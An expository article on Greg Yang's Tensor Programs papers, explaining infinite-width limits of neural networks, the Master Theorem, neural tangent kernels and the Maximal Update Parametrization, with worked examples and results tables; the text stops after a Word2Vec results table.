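# Greg Yang's Tensor Programs: a theory of how large neural networks scale

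## What Greg Yang set out to explain, and the papers of the series

Tensor Programs is a series of mathematical papers that Greg Yang and several co-authors published between 2019 and 2023. The papers give a general method for working out what a neural network computes as its layers become infinitely wide, and show how to use the results to adjust a network's settings as engineers make it larger. A Tensor Program is a computation written as a fixed sequence of matrix multiplications and functions applied coordinate by coordinate. Yang holds that practically every computation in deep learning can be written this way, so that one theorem about Tensor Programs can replace many theorems about particular networks.

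Yang began the series at Microsoft Research and became a founding member of Elon Musk's xAI in 2023. He has been an informal adviser there since January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Co-Founder Yang Leaves Musk's Startup* (2026).

### One small network

*Tensor Programs V* (2022), the most practical of the papers, contains an example network that fits on one line:

$$f(x) = V^\top U x = \sum_{\alpha=1}^{n} V_\alpha U_\alpha x$$

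The input x is a single number. Multiplying it by the weights $U_1, \dots, U_n$ gives the n numbers of the hidden layer, which the weights $V_1, \dots, V_n$ combine into one output. The **width** n is the number of neurons in a layer. The **depth** L is the number of layers, or of residual blocks in networks that add each block's output to its input. Most networks also apply a nonlinear function φ, such as tanh, to every hidden number, but the example omits it to keep the algebra short.

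**Initialization** is the choice of starting weights, usually random draws from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero. Here each $U_\alpha$ has variance 1 and each $V_\alpha$ has variance 1/n. Each term of the sum then has variance x²/n, so the output has variance x² at any width. Training changes the weights by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes how the error on one example or a small batch depends on each weight, then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The **learning rate** sets the size of the move. The learning rate and the initial variances are **hyperparameters**, settings chosen before training starts. Others include the schedule on which the learning rate falls and any constant multipliers on the weights.

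The papers compare networks of different widths using a notation for orders of size. A quantity is **Θ(n)** if it grows in proportion to n, up to constant factors, once n is large; a Θ(1) quantity neither grows nor vanishes. *Tensor Programs IIb* (Yang and Littwin, 2021) also applies the notation to vectors, where it refers to the typical size of one coordinate. A vector with n coordinates of about 1 each is therefore Θ(1), although its length is about √n.

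One training step on the small network puts the notation to use. With learning rate 1, the step replaces V by V + θU and U by U + θV, where θ is a Θ(1) number that depends on the data and the loss (the measure of error). The output becomes

$$\Big[(1+\theta^2)\sum_{\alpha=1}^{n} U_\alpha V_\alpha \;+\; \theta\sum_{\alpha=1}^{n}\big(U_\alpha^2 + V_\alpha^2\big)\Big]\,x.$$

The n squares $U_\alpha^2$ in the second sum average 1, so they add up to Θ(n). After the same step, the output of a network of width 10,000 is roughly ten times as large as that of a network of width 1,000, though the two outputs started at the same size.

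The problem is the **parametrization**, the rule for how initial weights, multipliers and learning rates change with a network's size. The example uses the standard parametrization, the default in common software such as PyTorch. It sets the variance of a layer's initial weights to one over the layer's number of inputs, and uses one learning rate for all layers and widths.

### Why theorists study infinite width

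No real network is infinitely wide, but the infinite-width limit is attractive because randomness averages out in it. Each number in a wide network is a sum of many small contributions, and probability theory has precise laws for such sums. For example, if n independent random numbers have mean zero and variance 1, their sum divided by √n approaches a Gaussian distribution as n grows, by the central limit theorem. The sum shrinks to zero if it is divided by n instead, and its typical size grows without bound if it is not divided at all. So a limit can replace a simulation with a formula, but whether a useful limit exists depends on how one scales the pieces. This dependence on scaling connects the subject to the design of real networks.

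The formulas can be accurate for networks of ordinary size. In the founding paper of the series, *Scaling Limits of Wide Neural Networks with Weight Sharing*, Yang (2019) computed how large the gradients should be in an LSTM, a type of network that reads sequences, and compared the result with simulations of 1,000 neurons. The theoretical curves lay exactly over the simulated averages, but the network had random weights and had not been trained. It is harder to tell whether large trained language and vision models are anywhere near an infinite limit, and the Kempner Institute's *Infinite Limits of Neural Networks*, an introduction from Harvard, treats this as the pressing question for the field.

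### Three lines of work before 2019

In 1994 Radford Neal discovered that a network with one hidden layer and random weights becomes a **Gaussian process** as its width grows. A Gaussian process is a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian, so a mean for each input and a covariance for each pair describe it completely. The small network shows why this happens, once φ is back in place. Its output, the sum of the terms $V_\alpha \phi(U_\alpha x)$, has n independent parts of variance about 1/n each, and the central limit theorem does the rest. In a deep network the calculation runs layer by layer. If Σ is the covariance between the signals from two inputs x and x′, then

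$$\Sigma^{l}(x,x') = \sigma_w^2\, \mathbb{E}[\phi(z)\phi(z')] + \sigma_b^2,$$

where z and z′ are Gaussian with the covariances of layer l − 1, and $\sigma_w^2$ and $\sigma_b^2$ set the initial variances of the weights and of the biases (constants added at each layer). A Gaussian process can make predictions from data by a closed formula, with no network to train, and researchers used converted networks to set records among Gaussian processes on standard image benchmarks.

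Work on **signal propagation** tracked the same covariances forward through many layers and the gradients backward. In a badly initialized deep network, the gradients explode or vanish before they reach the early layers. Researchers used the theory to pick initial variances that avoid this, and one group trained a convolutional network (the kind common in image recognition) 10,000 layers deep without the usual stabilizing devices. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients, multiplies by the transposes of the weight matrices used in the forward pass, but the backward half of the theory treated these as fresh, independent matrices. The predictions were good, although there was no general proof that this assumption was justified.

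The third line concerned training itself. In 2018 Arthur Jacot and colleagues introduced the **neural tangent kernel** (NTK),

$$K(x,\bar{x}) = \langle \nabla_w f(x), \nabla_w f(\bar{x}) \rangle,$$

the inner product of the output's gradients, with respect to all the weights w, at two inputs. If SGD takes a small step on the input $\bar{x}$ with learning rate η, the output at x changes by about $-\eta\chi K(x,\bar{x})$, where χ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output. The kernel thus measures how a training step on one input changes the network's output on another. Jacot and colleagues showed that, for fully connected networks with suitably scaled weights, K approaches a fixed function as width grows and then stays there throughout training.

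The small network can illustrate this too. Write V as v/√n, where each $v_\alpha$ has variance 1, and train v in place of V. (This is the NTK parametrization.) The kernel is then $x\bar{x}$ times the average of $U_\alpha^2 + v_\alpha^2$ over the n neurons, which tends to $2x\bar{x}$. A training step moves each weight by only about 1/√n, too little to disturb the average, and the kernel remains $2x\bar{x}$. With a fixed kernel, training acts like a linear method. For squared error and very small steps, the gap between the outputs and the correct labels $f^*$ after time t is

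$$f_t - f^* = e^{-\eta K t}(f_0 - f^*),$$

which shrinks to zero on the training data whenever the matrix K is invertible. Here was an explanation of how gradient descent can fit data perfectly despite a loss with no simple shape. It came at a price that Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, later put at the centre of the series: a network in this limit keeps the internal features it had at initialization.

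### One architecture at a time

Theorists had to derive all three theories from scratch for each new network design. *Tensor Programs III* (Yang, 2020) gives the example of moving from fully connected to convolutional networks, where the position of a pixel enters the calculation and theorists had to work out how this changed the argument.

Recurrent networks were a harder problem. The layer-by-layer calculation above works because each layer has its own random matrix, which is still a fresh draw given the values in the layer below. A recurrent network reads a sentence word by word and applies the same matrix W at every word. After the first use, the network's state depends on W, so given that state, the entries of W are no longer independent Gaussians and the proof fails. The original NTK argument had a similar weakness because it let the widths go to infinity one layer after another, which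 makes no sense when the layers share their weights.

Yang (2019) wrote in *Tensor Programs I* that "theory will never catch up to practice" at the rate of one paper per architecture. Researchers nevertheless continued to work this way. *Tensor Programs II* (Yang, 2020) lists separate NTK papers by other researchers on convolutional, graph, recurrent and attention networks, all later than the founding paper. Yang instead chose to prove results about the language used to write networks down. These results then apply to any architecture the language can express, through what he calls the Master Theorem.

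### What Yang wanted from the theory

In an undated copy of his home page, from his time at xAI, Yang names the ultimate goal as "a Theory of Everything for large scale deep learning". Such a theory would give the best way to scale neural networks and an understanding of them robust enough "to guide safety and alignment efforts". When xAI launched in July 2023, he also used the phrase in a post that Digital Trends reported, and called developing such a theory "central to taking AI to the next level".

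Yang calls the scaling half of the goal the **Optimal Scaling Thesis**. In the abstract of his talk *The unreasonable effectiveness of mathematics in large scale deep learning*, he says it links "infinite-size limits for general notions of 'size'" with "the optimal design of large models in practice". Width and depth are two notions of size. His example is hyperparameter transfer, the practice of tuning a small model and copying its settings to a large one. A nearly identical abstract from the Flatiron Institute (2023) also presents the thesis as a way for theory to "reliably guide the future of AI". Neither abstract defines "optimal" or offers a proof, so the thesis is best read as a conjecture.

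### The papers and the order of their writing

The papers in the series are numbered more by subject than by date, but the table below lists them by date. Its answers for IVb, VI and the unnumbered paper on the spectral condition are based on the summaries on Yang's home page. ML Anthology's index of his publications, *Yang, Greg*, lists Dingli Yu, Chen Zhu and Soufiane Hayou as co-authors of VI. It also lists a 2023 conference paper by Etai Littwin and Yang with nearly the same title as *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023).

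| Paper | Date | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding paper, Yang | Feb 2019 | Can one framework give the wide limits of all the usual architectures? | Yes: write the computation as a Tensor Program and derive the limit from it. |
| I, Yang | Oct 2019 | Do wide random networks of any architecture become Gaussian processes? | Yes, including recurrent networks and transformers. |
| II, Yang | June 2020 | Does the NTK of any architecture settle to a fixed function at initialization? | Yes, and one can compute it. |
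| III, Yang | Sept 2020 | Does the method still work if a program uses matrices and their transposes freely? | Yes; the paper proves the general Master Theorem. |
| IV, Yang and Hu | Nov 2020 | Can an infinitely wide network learn features? | Yes, but not in the standard or NTK parametrization; the paper proposes μP, which allows it. |
| IIb, Yang and Littwin | May 2021 | Does the NTK stay fixed during training for any architecture? | Yes, in the NTK parametrization. |
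| *Tensor Programs V* | March 2022 | Can settings tuned on a small model serve a large one? | Many can, if both models use μP. |
| *Tensor Programs IVb* | Aug 2023 | Does the theory of IV extend beyond SGD? | Yes, to Adam and other optimizers that adapt the step for each weight. |
| VI, Yang, Yu, Zhu and Hayou | 2023 | How should settings change as depth grows too? | By Depth-μP when each residual block has one layer; two-layer blocks run into basic limitations. |
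| *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* | 2023 | Is there a simple way to state μP? | Yes: the most a weight matrix can stretch a vector should scale as √(outputs/inputs). |

Yang says he meant to write IV straight after the founding paper, and he and Hu call IV the original motivation for the whole series. But the founding paper was dense and its notation cumbersome, so he decided to present the groundwork more clearly first. Papers I to III do this by rewriting most of the 2019 results for a wider audience, with some improvements. Writing them delayed IV by almost two years. IIb came after III but is numbered out of sequence because it returns to the subject of II, using the general theorem from III.

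Yang recalls that he and his colleagues had finished most of the basic experiments for V before he began to write II, and that by then his only reason for completing II to IV was to give V enough of a foundation. II appeared in June 2020 and V in March 2022, so those experiments were more than a year and a half old when V came out. The spectral-condition paper has no number because Yang hoped more people would open a paper that did not seem to belong to the series, which had a reputation for being hard to read.

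## The Master Theorem: computing what a very wide network does

A Tensor Program starts with random matrices and random vectors and computes further vectors from them, one per line. The version of the language that Yang uses in *Tensor Programs III*, called NETSOR⊤, has two instructions:

- **MatMul** multiplies a vector x by a matrix W or by its transpose, which gives Wx or Wᵀx.
- **Nonlin** applies a fixed function φ to one or more vectors coordinate by coordinate. Coordinate α of the result depends only on coordinate α of each input vector.

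Every vector has n coordinates and every matrix is n × n, though Yang also treats layers of unequal width. The matrices are independent of one another, and each has independent Gaussian entries with mean zero and variance $\sigma_W^2/n$. The initial vectors are also Gaussian and may be correlated with one another, but their coordinates at different positions α are independent. The number of lines in the program stays fixed as n grows.

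### A network written as a program

A network with two hidden layers and a single number x as its input computes

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt n}\, v^\top \phi\big(W\phi(Ux)\big).$$

Here the entries of U and v have variance 1, and those of W have variance 1/n. The program below runs the forward pass, then the backward pass. It computes the gradients of √n·f because the factor √n keeps their coordinates at Θ(1).

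| Line | Instruction | Role in the network |
|---|---|---|
| g = Ux | initial vector | input to the first hidden layer |
| v | initial vector | output weights |
| a = φ(g) | Nonlin | output of the first hidden layer |
| h = Wa | MatMul | input to the second hidden layer |
| b = φ(h) | Nonlin | output of the second hidden layer |
| e = v·φ′(h) | Nonlin | gradient with respect to h |
| c = Wᵀe | MatMul | gradient with respect to a |
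| d = c·φ′(g) | Nonlin | gradient with respect to g |

Training can be written in the same format. An SGD step adds to W a multiple of the matrix eaᵀ, whose entry in row α and column β is $e_\alpha a_\beta$. If the next forward pass produces a new vector a′ in the first layer, the updated matrix maps it to Wa′ plus a multiple of e(aᵀa′), so the program can keep using the original W as long as it can also compute aᵀa′/n. Yang and Littwin therefore use an extended language with a third instruction, Moment, which averages over coordinates and makes the average available to later lines. The program for a hundred training steps is long, but its only matrices are still the initial random ones.

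### The theorem and its rules

The **Master Theorem** concerns a random number $Z^x$ that one can construct for each vector x in a program. When n is large, a histogram of the coordinates of x looks like the distribution of $Z^x$. More precisely, take any vectors $x^1,\dots,x^k$ in the program and any function ψ that grows no faster than a polynomial. Then

$$\frac1n\sum_{\alpha=1}^{n}\psi(x^1_\alpha,\dots,x^k_\alpha)\;\longrightarrow\;\mathbb E\,\psi(Z^{x^1},\dots,Z^{x^k})$$

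almost surely (with probability one) as n → ∞. The functions inside the program must obey the same growth condition, which admits tanh, ReLU (the function that replaces negative numbers by zero) and the derivative of ReLU. On the left is an average over the neurons of one random network. On the right is a fixed number that one can calculate from the text of the program without drawing any weights. Choosing ψ(x, y) = xy gives the limit of xᵀy/n, the kind of average from which the Gaussian process covariance and the NTK are built.

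The Zs of the initial vectors have the joint Gaussian distribution of those vectors' coordinates. A Nonlin line carries over directly: if y = φ(x), then $Z^y = \phi(Z^x)$. For a MatMul line, Z is the sum of a Gaussian part and a correction,

$$Z^{Wx} = \hat Z^{Wx} + \dot Z^{Wx}.$$

The Gaussian part $\hat Z^{Wx}$ has mean zero and is what one would get if the program never used Wᵀ. Two products with the same matrix have covariance

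$$\mathrm{Cov}(\hat Z^{Wx}, \hat Z^{Wy}) = \sigma_W^2\,\mathbb E[Z^xZ^y],$$

while products with different matrices have independent Gaussian parts. For this purpose W and Wᵀ count as different matrices, which they are not, and the correction makes up for the error:

$$\dot Z^{Wx} = \sigma_W^2\sum_{y} Z^y\;\mathbb E\,\frac{\partial Z^x}{\partial \hat Z^{W^\top y}}.$$

The sum runs over the earlier products Wᵀy used to compute x, and the derivative measures how strongly x depends on each of them. If there are no such products, the correction is zero.

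The Gaussian description needs a correction because yᵀ(Wx) = (Wᵀy)ᵀx. If x depends on Wᵀy, the right side is generally of order n, so Wx must be correlated with y. Yang proved that the Gaussian description misses only correlations of this kind. The correction term was already known as the Onsager correction in approximate message passing, a family of algorithms that recover a signal from noisy measurements by repeatedly multiplying by a matrix and its transpose. Those algorithms subtract the term at every step, while the Master Theorem accounts for it through any computation.

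In the network above, the line c = Wᵀe comes after h = Wa, so a correction might appear. By the formula it equals

$$Z^a\;\mathbb E\big[Z^v\phi''(Z^h)\big] = Z^a\;\mathbb E[Z^v]\;\mathbb E[\phi''(Z^h)] = 0,$$

because the output weights v have mean zero and are independent of h. This is why researchers on signal propagation got good predictions when they replaced the transposed matrices of the backward pass by fresh ones. With output weights of mean 1 the correction would in general not vanish, and their shortcut would give wrong answers.

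### Two examples with a matrix and its transpose

Let A have independent Gaussian entries of variance 1/n, and let v be a standard Gaussian vector independent of A. Each coordinate of Av is then roughly a standard Gaussian. If multiplying by Aᵀ were like multiplying by a new random matrix, AᵀAv would again have coordinates of variance 1, unrelated to v. Writing out one coordinate shows otherwise:

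$$(A^\top A v)_\alpha = \sum_{\beta} A_{\beta\alpha}^2\, v_\alpha \;+\; \sum_{\beta}\sum_{\gamma\neq\alpha} A_{\beta\alpha}A_{\beta\gamma}v_\gamma.$$

The first sum contains n squares that average 1/n, so it tends to $v_\alpha$. The second has about n² uncorrelated terms, each of variance 1/n², and tends to a standard Gaussian S independent of $v_\alpha$. Hence Z = $Z^v$ + S, which has variance 2. The rules give the same answer, since the derivative of $Z^{Av}$ with respect to its own Gaussian part is 1, which makes the correction $Z^v$.

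Now put a ReLU between the two multiplications and consider Aᵀφ(Av). Expanding in the entries of A no longer works, because φ does not distribute over a sum, but the rules apply as before. Write G for the standard Gaussian $Z^{Av}$. The slope of ReLU is 1 when G is positive and 0 when it is negative, so its expected value is ½ and the correction is ½$Z^v$. The Gaussian part has variance E[φ(G)²] = ½, half of E[G²]. In total,

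$$Z = \tfrac12 Z^v + \text{Gaussian noise of variance } \tfrac12,$$

with variance ¼ + ½ = ¾, where fresh noise would give ½. One can check the coefficient of $Z^v$ independently: vᵀAᵀφ(Av)/n is the same number as (Av)ᵀφ(Av)/n, which tends to E[Gφ(G)] = ½.

### How the proof works

Yang proves the theorem by induction on the lines of the program. Suppose it holds for all the vectors so far, and the next line is Ah. The earlier lines have already used A, so given their results A is no longer a fresh random matrix. But each earlier use amounts to a linear equation, such as Ay = x or Aᵀy = x with x and y known, and there is an exact formula for a Gaussian matrix subject to linear equations:

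$$A = E + \Pi_1\tilde A\,\Pi_2.$$

The earlier results determine the matrix E, and Ã is an independent copy of A. The projections Π₁ and Π₂ remove only the few directions that the equations fix.

Multiplying by h splits the new vector the same way. The determined part, Eh, is a combination of earlier vectors, and its coefficients depend on averages that converge by the induction hypothesis. The other part is fresh Gaussian noise whose coordinates are nearly independent. A law of large numbers then gives the limit for the new vector, which completes the induction step.

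For AᵀAv, the only equation is Av = y. It leaves

$$A^\top y = \frac{\|y\|^2}{\|v\|^2}\,v + \text{fresh noise},$$

and since both squared lengths are about n, the coefficient tends to 1. This is the $Z^v$ found above.

Two difficulties take up much of the full proof. The first is that some functions, such as the derivative of ReLU, have jumps, so a small error in a coefficient might cause a large error in the result. Yang handles this by averaging over the fresh Gaussian noise, which smooths the jump, and by proving a new law of large numbers for weakly correlated Gaussians. The second is that the coefficients involve the inverse of a matrix of inner products between earlier vectors, so they could grow without bound if those vectors became linearly dependent only in the limit. Yang rules this out by proving that if some Zs satisfy a linear relation, the corresponding vectors almost surely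 satisfy exactly the same relation once n is large enough. He calls this property rank stability.

### What each wider language made possible

*Tensor Programs I* leaves out transposes, so every correction is zero, and Yang could prove the Gaussian process result for any architecture that this smaller language can express. The network's outputs have the form vᵀy/√n, where v appears nowhere else in the program. Given all the other weights, the outputs for different inputs are jointly Gaussian with covariances yᵀy′/n. The Master Theorem gives the limits of these covariances.

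Recurrent networks, which the layer-by-layer argument could not handle, need no special treatment because a program can reuse W any number of times. Yang's example is a network that reads a seven-word and a nine-word sentence and produces one number after each word. By the theorem, all 16 numbers are jointly Gaussian. In simulations with 1,000 neurons, the two numbers produced after the last word of each sentence followed the predicted joint distribution.

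The language of II admits transposes under a condition that backward passes normally meet. It permits Wᵀe in the network above, where e contains the independent output weights v, and excludes AᵀAv. This was enough for the NTK at initialization. In the NTK parametrization, the kernel of the example network is

$$K(x,\bar x) = \frac{b^\top \bar b}{n} \;+\; \frac{e^\top\bar e}{n}\cdot\frac{a^\top\bar a}{n} \;+\; x\bar x\,\frac{d^\top\bar d}{n},$$

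where a bar marks the vectors that the program computes for the input $\bar x$. The three terms come from the gradients with respect to v, W and U. Every fraction is an average over coordinates, so K converges to a number that one can calculate.

The condition fails once training begins, because the new first-layer vector a′ depends on Wᵀe and the next forward pass multiplies a′ by W. Following the kernel through training therefore required the unrestricted theorem of III, which Yang and Littwin applied in IIb, in the version for programs with averages. As in the one-line example network, a training step in the NTK parametrization is too small to change the Zs, so the limit of K stays fixed for any architecture.

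Yang also used the unrestricted theorem to reprove classical facts about random matrices. The **semicircle law** describes the eigenvalues of W + Wᵀ when the entries of W have variance 1/(2n). For large n, their histogram has the shape $\sqrt{4-x^2}$. Yang writes a program that repeatedly applies W + Wᵀ to a random vector z. After t steps, Z is a coefficient times $Z^z$ plus independent noise, and the coefficient is the average t-th power of the eigenvalues. For t = 2, 4, 6 and 8, the coefficients are 1, 2, 5 and 14. These are the Catalan numbers, the known even moments of the semicircle. The coefficients come entirely from the correction terms, without which the average squared eigenvalue would come out as zero. A similar argument proves the Marchenko–Pastur law, which describes the squared singular values of a random matrix.

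For deep learning, the more useful result of III concerns the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of one layer with respect to an earlier one. For a fully connected network it is a product

$$J = W^L D^{L-1} W^{L-1}\cdots W^2 D^1,$$

where each $D^l$ is a diagonal matrix containing the slopes φ′ at layer l. The singular values of J are the factors by which the network stretches or shrinks an error signal on its way back. If they stay close to 1, gradients neither explode nor vanish. To calculate them, earlier researchers had assumed that the Ws and Ds were *asymptotically free*, the analogue for large matrices of independence. (Formally: take polynomials in the matrices of each group, subtract from each its average eigenvalue, and multiply them so that neighbours come from different groups. The average eigenvalue of the product must tend to zero.) Freeness makes it possible to work out the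 spectrum of a product from the spectra of its factors.

Yang's **Free Independence Principle** proves the assumption for any randomly initialized network that a program can express, even though the Ds depend on the Ws through every layer below. The earlier calculations were therefore correct, and they extend to other architectures. The principle applies only to random weights, and Yang makes no claim about trained ones.

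One gap remained. Adam, the optimizer behind most large models, rescales the gradient entry by entry, and its first step essentially keeps only the sign of each entry. For a batch of examples i, the gradient of W has entries $\sum_i e^i_\alpha a^i_\beta$. The sign of such a sum does not split into one factor for the row and one for the column, so the trick of storing an update as a few vectors fails. *Tensor Programs IVb* adds an instruction for nonlinear outer products, which in its simplest form is

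$$y_\alpha = \frac1n\sum_{\beta=1}^n \psi(x_\alpha, x_\beta).$$

The limit is the average of ψ with its first argument fixed at $Z^x$ and its second drawn from an independent copy of $Z^x$. With this instruction, a program can multiply a vector by a matrix that Adam has updated. The paper proves a Master Theorem for the larger language.

### Which architectures "any architecture" includes

In *Tensor Programs I*, a standard architecture is any combination of fully connected, recurrent and convolutional layers, skip connections, pooling, attention and the two usual kinds of normalization. *Tensor Programs IVb* instead defines an architecture as a family of functions, one for each width n, with a fixed number of inputs and outputs and a fixed number of parameter matrices, vectors and scalars. An architecture is *representable* if a single program computes its outputs at every width. "Any architecture"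 means any representable one, and the paper mentions no network in practical use that falls outside the definition.

Attention, however, fits only if its scaling is changed. An attention layer compares two words using a score, the inner product qᵀk of two vectors, which transformers usually divide by √n. *Infinite-Width Limit of a Single Attention Layer* (Sakai, Karakida and Imaizumi, 2025) points out that Yang's Gaussian process result for transformers assumes division by n. At initialization the inner product is a sum of n uncorrelated terms with mean zero, so dividing by n sends it to zero, and an infinitely wide layer gives every word the same weight. With the usual √n, the scores stay random at any width. Sakai and colleagues worked out the limit in this case for one layer with finitely many attention heads (parallel copies of the comparison). The output is Gaussian given the scores,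 but its overall distribution is not. Simulations at finite width agreed with this. The claim that wide transformers are Gaussian processes is therefore true of transformers that divide by n, or of those with infinitely many heads.

### Weights, widths and training steps

The theorem in III requires Gaussian initial weights, but many practitioners draw theirs from a uniform distribution. Golikov and Yang proved in *Non-Gaussian Tensor Programs* (2022) that only the mean and variance of the distribution matter for hidden matrices. The exact distribution still matters for parameters with only one dimension that grows with n, such as biases and the input and output weights.

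Their example uses the same vector U for input and output, f(x) = Uᵀφ(Ux)/n, with a φ that keeps numbers between −½ and ½ unchanged and sends all others to zero. If every entry of U is +1 or −1, f(1) is exactly 0, but with Gaussian entries of the same variance, f(1) tends to about 0.03 as n grows. The proof assumes infinitely differentiable nonlinearities, which excludes ReLU but allows smooth functions arbitrarily close to it.

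The theorems of papers I to III give no rate of convergence, so they cannot be used to work out how wide a network must be before the limit describes it well. *Tensor Programs IVb* shows that the averages in a program differ from their limits by about 1/√n, up to slowly growing factors. Agazzi, Mosig García and Trevisan (2026), in *Quantitative Gaussian-Process Limits of Tensor Programs*, bound the distance between the whole distribution of a finite network's vectors and its Gaussian limit. The bound is a constant times the sum of 1/√m over the hidden widths m, so making every hidden layer four times as wide halves it. It covers recurrent networks and others that reuse their weights, but it requires functions of bounded slope. It also requires programs without transposes, so it applies to networks at initialization and not during training.

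Researchers use the theory to compare trained networks of different widths. *Transferable Graph Metanetworks* (Ma, Dayan and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that take another network's weights as input and predict its properties. It uses the infinite-width theory of adaptive optimizers to prove that such a predictor can be trained on small networks and still work on much wider ones, provided that the input networks were trained in μP. In experiments, the predictor remained reliable on networks up to 42 times as wide as those it was trained on.

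The restriction on training time is harder to remove. All of the series' theorems about training fix the number of steps and then let n grow, but large language models commonly train for more steps than any of their layers has neurons. The 1/√n rate does not guarantee accuracy over that many steps, because its constant can depend on the program, and every training step makes the program longer.

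## How scaling rules decide whether a large network learns features

The Master Theorem gives the infinite-width limit of a network under any scaling rule, but it does not show which rule to use. To decide, Yang and his co-authors classify all the rules of a given form by the limits they produce and choose the best. They did this first for width under SGD, then for width under Adam, and then for depth. One rule is clearly best for width, but for depth this is true only in networks simpler than a transformer.

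### The possible rules for width

Yang and Hu consider a fully connected network with L hidden layers of n neurons each and weight matrices $W^1,\dots,W^{L+1}$. An **abc-parametrization** fixes three kinds of exponent:

- Each matrix is $W^l = n^{-a_l}w^l$, where $w^l$ contains the numbers that training adjusts.
- The entries of $w^l$ start with variance $n^{-2b_l}$.
- The learning rate is $\eta n^{-c}$, where η does not depend on width.

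The initial network depends only on the sum $a_l+b_l$, but training also depends on $a_l$ separately. The gradient with respect to $w^l$ contains a factor of $n^{-a_l}$, and converting the change in $w^l$ back to a change in $W^l$ multiplies it by $n^{-a_l}$ again, so a step changes $W^l$ in proportion to $n^{-2a_l}$. Raising $a_l$ and lowering $b_l$ by the same amount therefore leaves the initial network unchanged but effectively gives that layer a smaller learning rate.

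Many choices of exponents are useless. A rule is *unstable* if the activations or the output grow without bound as n grows, and *trivial* if training leaves the output unchanged in the limit. For the remaining rules, everything depends on a number r, defined so that training changes each coordinate of the last hidden layer by about $n^{-r}$. If the output weights have a size of about $n^{-s}$ during training, then

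$$r = s + c - 1 + \min(2a_1+1,\;2a_2,\;\dots,\;2a_L).$$

Here s is the smaller of two exponents: $a_{L+1}+b_{L+1}$, which gives the size of the initial output weights, and $2a_{L+1}+c$, which gives the size of the changes that training makes to them. Every stable rule has r ≥ 0. Yang and Hu proved that a stable, nontrivial rule gives feature learning if r = 0 and a kernel limit, in which training acts like a linear method with a fixed kernel, if r > 0. They call this the **Dynamical Dichotomy** because every such rule gives exactly one of the two.

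The result does not follow from the definitions, since feature learning concerns the hidden layers and a kernel limit concerns the output. The theorem rules out a limit in which the features stay fixed but the output responds nonlinearly to errors. It also rules out one in which the features change but their inner products stay the same, as they would under a rotation. In a kernel limit, fine-tuning a pretrained network on a new task gives no better result than starting from random weights, even if the whole network is fine-tuned.

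The proof covers tanh and a smooth approximation of ReLU. Some assumption like this about the nonlinearity is necessary, because a linear network with one hidden layer both learns features and has a kernel limit when only its first layer is trained.

| | Standard, learning rate ∝ 1/n | NTK | μP |
|---|---|---|---|
| a: input, hidden, output | 0, 0, 0 | 0, ½, ½ | −½, 0, ½ |
| b: input, hidden, output | 0, ½, ½ | 0, 0, 0 | ½, ½, ½ |
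| c | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| r | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| Limit | kernel | kernel | feature learning |

### Why the usual rules leave the features fixed

Take a linear network with two hidden layers, f = VᵀWh with h = Ux, and train only W. Under the standard rule the entries of V and W have variance 1/n. If χ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output, one step at learning rate $n^{-c}$ changes W by $-n^{-c}\chi Vh^\top$. On the same input, the second hidden layer and the output then change by

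$$\Delta(Wh) = -n^{-c}\chi\,(h^\top h)\,V, \qquad \Delta f = -n^{-c}\chi\,(h^\top h)(V^\top V).$$

Since hᵀh is of order n and VᵀV is about 1, the output changes by about $n^{1-c}$. This change grows without bound as n increases unless c is at least 1, so the learning rate must shrink at least as fast as 1/n. When it shrinks like 1/n, the change in the hidden layer is a constant times V, whose coordinates are only about 1/√n.

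The output can change while the features stay nearly fixed because each neuron's change is proportional to its own output weight. The change in the output is therefore a sum of n products, each of a change of size 1/√n and a weight of size 1/√n. These products all have the same sign, so their total is Θ(1). At initialization, the terms in the output sum have random signs and mostly cancel, but output weights sized for that random sum are too large once the terms share a sign after a training step. The NTK rule has output weights of the same size and the same defect.

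The **Maximal Update Parametrization** (μP) shrinks the output weights by a further factor of √n, to about 1/n each. The learning rate can then stay constant as n grows, and every neuron has to change by Θ(1) to move the output by Θ(1). The smaller output weights also reduce the input layer's gradients to about 1/n, which would leave that layer nearly frozen, so μP multiplies its effective learning rate by n. Yang and Hu proved that μP is the only stable abc-parametrization in which every layer's update has the largest possible effect and the initial output weights also contribute fully to the change in the output. In other feature-learning parametrizations, at least one of these contributions vanishes as n grows.

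The one-line network f = VᵀUx shows the difference in numbers. Under μP, V starts with variance 1/n² and a step replaces V by V + θU/n and U by U + θnV. Starting from an output near zero, the first step changes f/x by

$$\theta\cdot\frac1n\sum_{\alpha=1}^n\big(U_\alpha^2+(nV_\alpha)^2\big)\approx 2\theta.$$

The table compares this with the standard rule for θ = 0.1, first at learning rate 1 and then with the rate cut to 1/n.

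| Rule | Change in f/x, width 100 | Change in f/x, width 10,000 | Typical change in a hidden weight $U_\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, rate 1 | about 10 | about 1,000 | 0.01, then 0.001 |
| Standard, rate 1/n | about 0.1 | about 0.1 | 0.0001, then 0.0000001 |
| μP | about 0.2 | about 0.2 | 0.1 at both widths |

A second μP step with the same θ adds 0.204 in the limit, because the first step changed the hidden weights. With a fixed kernel, it would add 0.2 again.

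Ordinary networks can still learn features. Under the standard rule, their features change less as width grows, but they still change at any finite width. The theorem shows that the standard rule's infinite-width limit is a poor model of these networks, and that wider networks behave less and less like the narrow ones on which engineers test their settings.

### Word analogies and handwritten characters

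With a nonlinear φ, the computation needed to find a μP limit exactly grows at least exponentially with the number of training steps. Yang and Hu therefore used linear networks with one hidden layer for their realistic tests. The μP limit of such a network is the same as a finite linear network that has as many hidden neurons as inputs and outputs combined and starts from particular, non-random weights.

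The first test used Word2Vec, an early method of language pretraining that predicts a word from the average of the words around it. After training, the hidden layer gives a vector for each word. To answer "what is to *queen* as *man* is to *woman*?", the program computes man − woman + queen and picks the word whose vector has the largest inner product with the result. The training texts were text8, with a vocabulary of 71,291 words, and the larger fil9, with 142,276, both taken from a 2006 copy of Wikipedia.

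| Correct analogies (%) | Width 256 | Width 1,024 | μP limit | Kernel limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text8 | 41.58 | 42.56 | 43.31 | 0 |
| fil9 | 54.24 | 55.69 | 56.45 | 0 |

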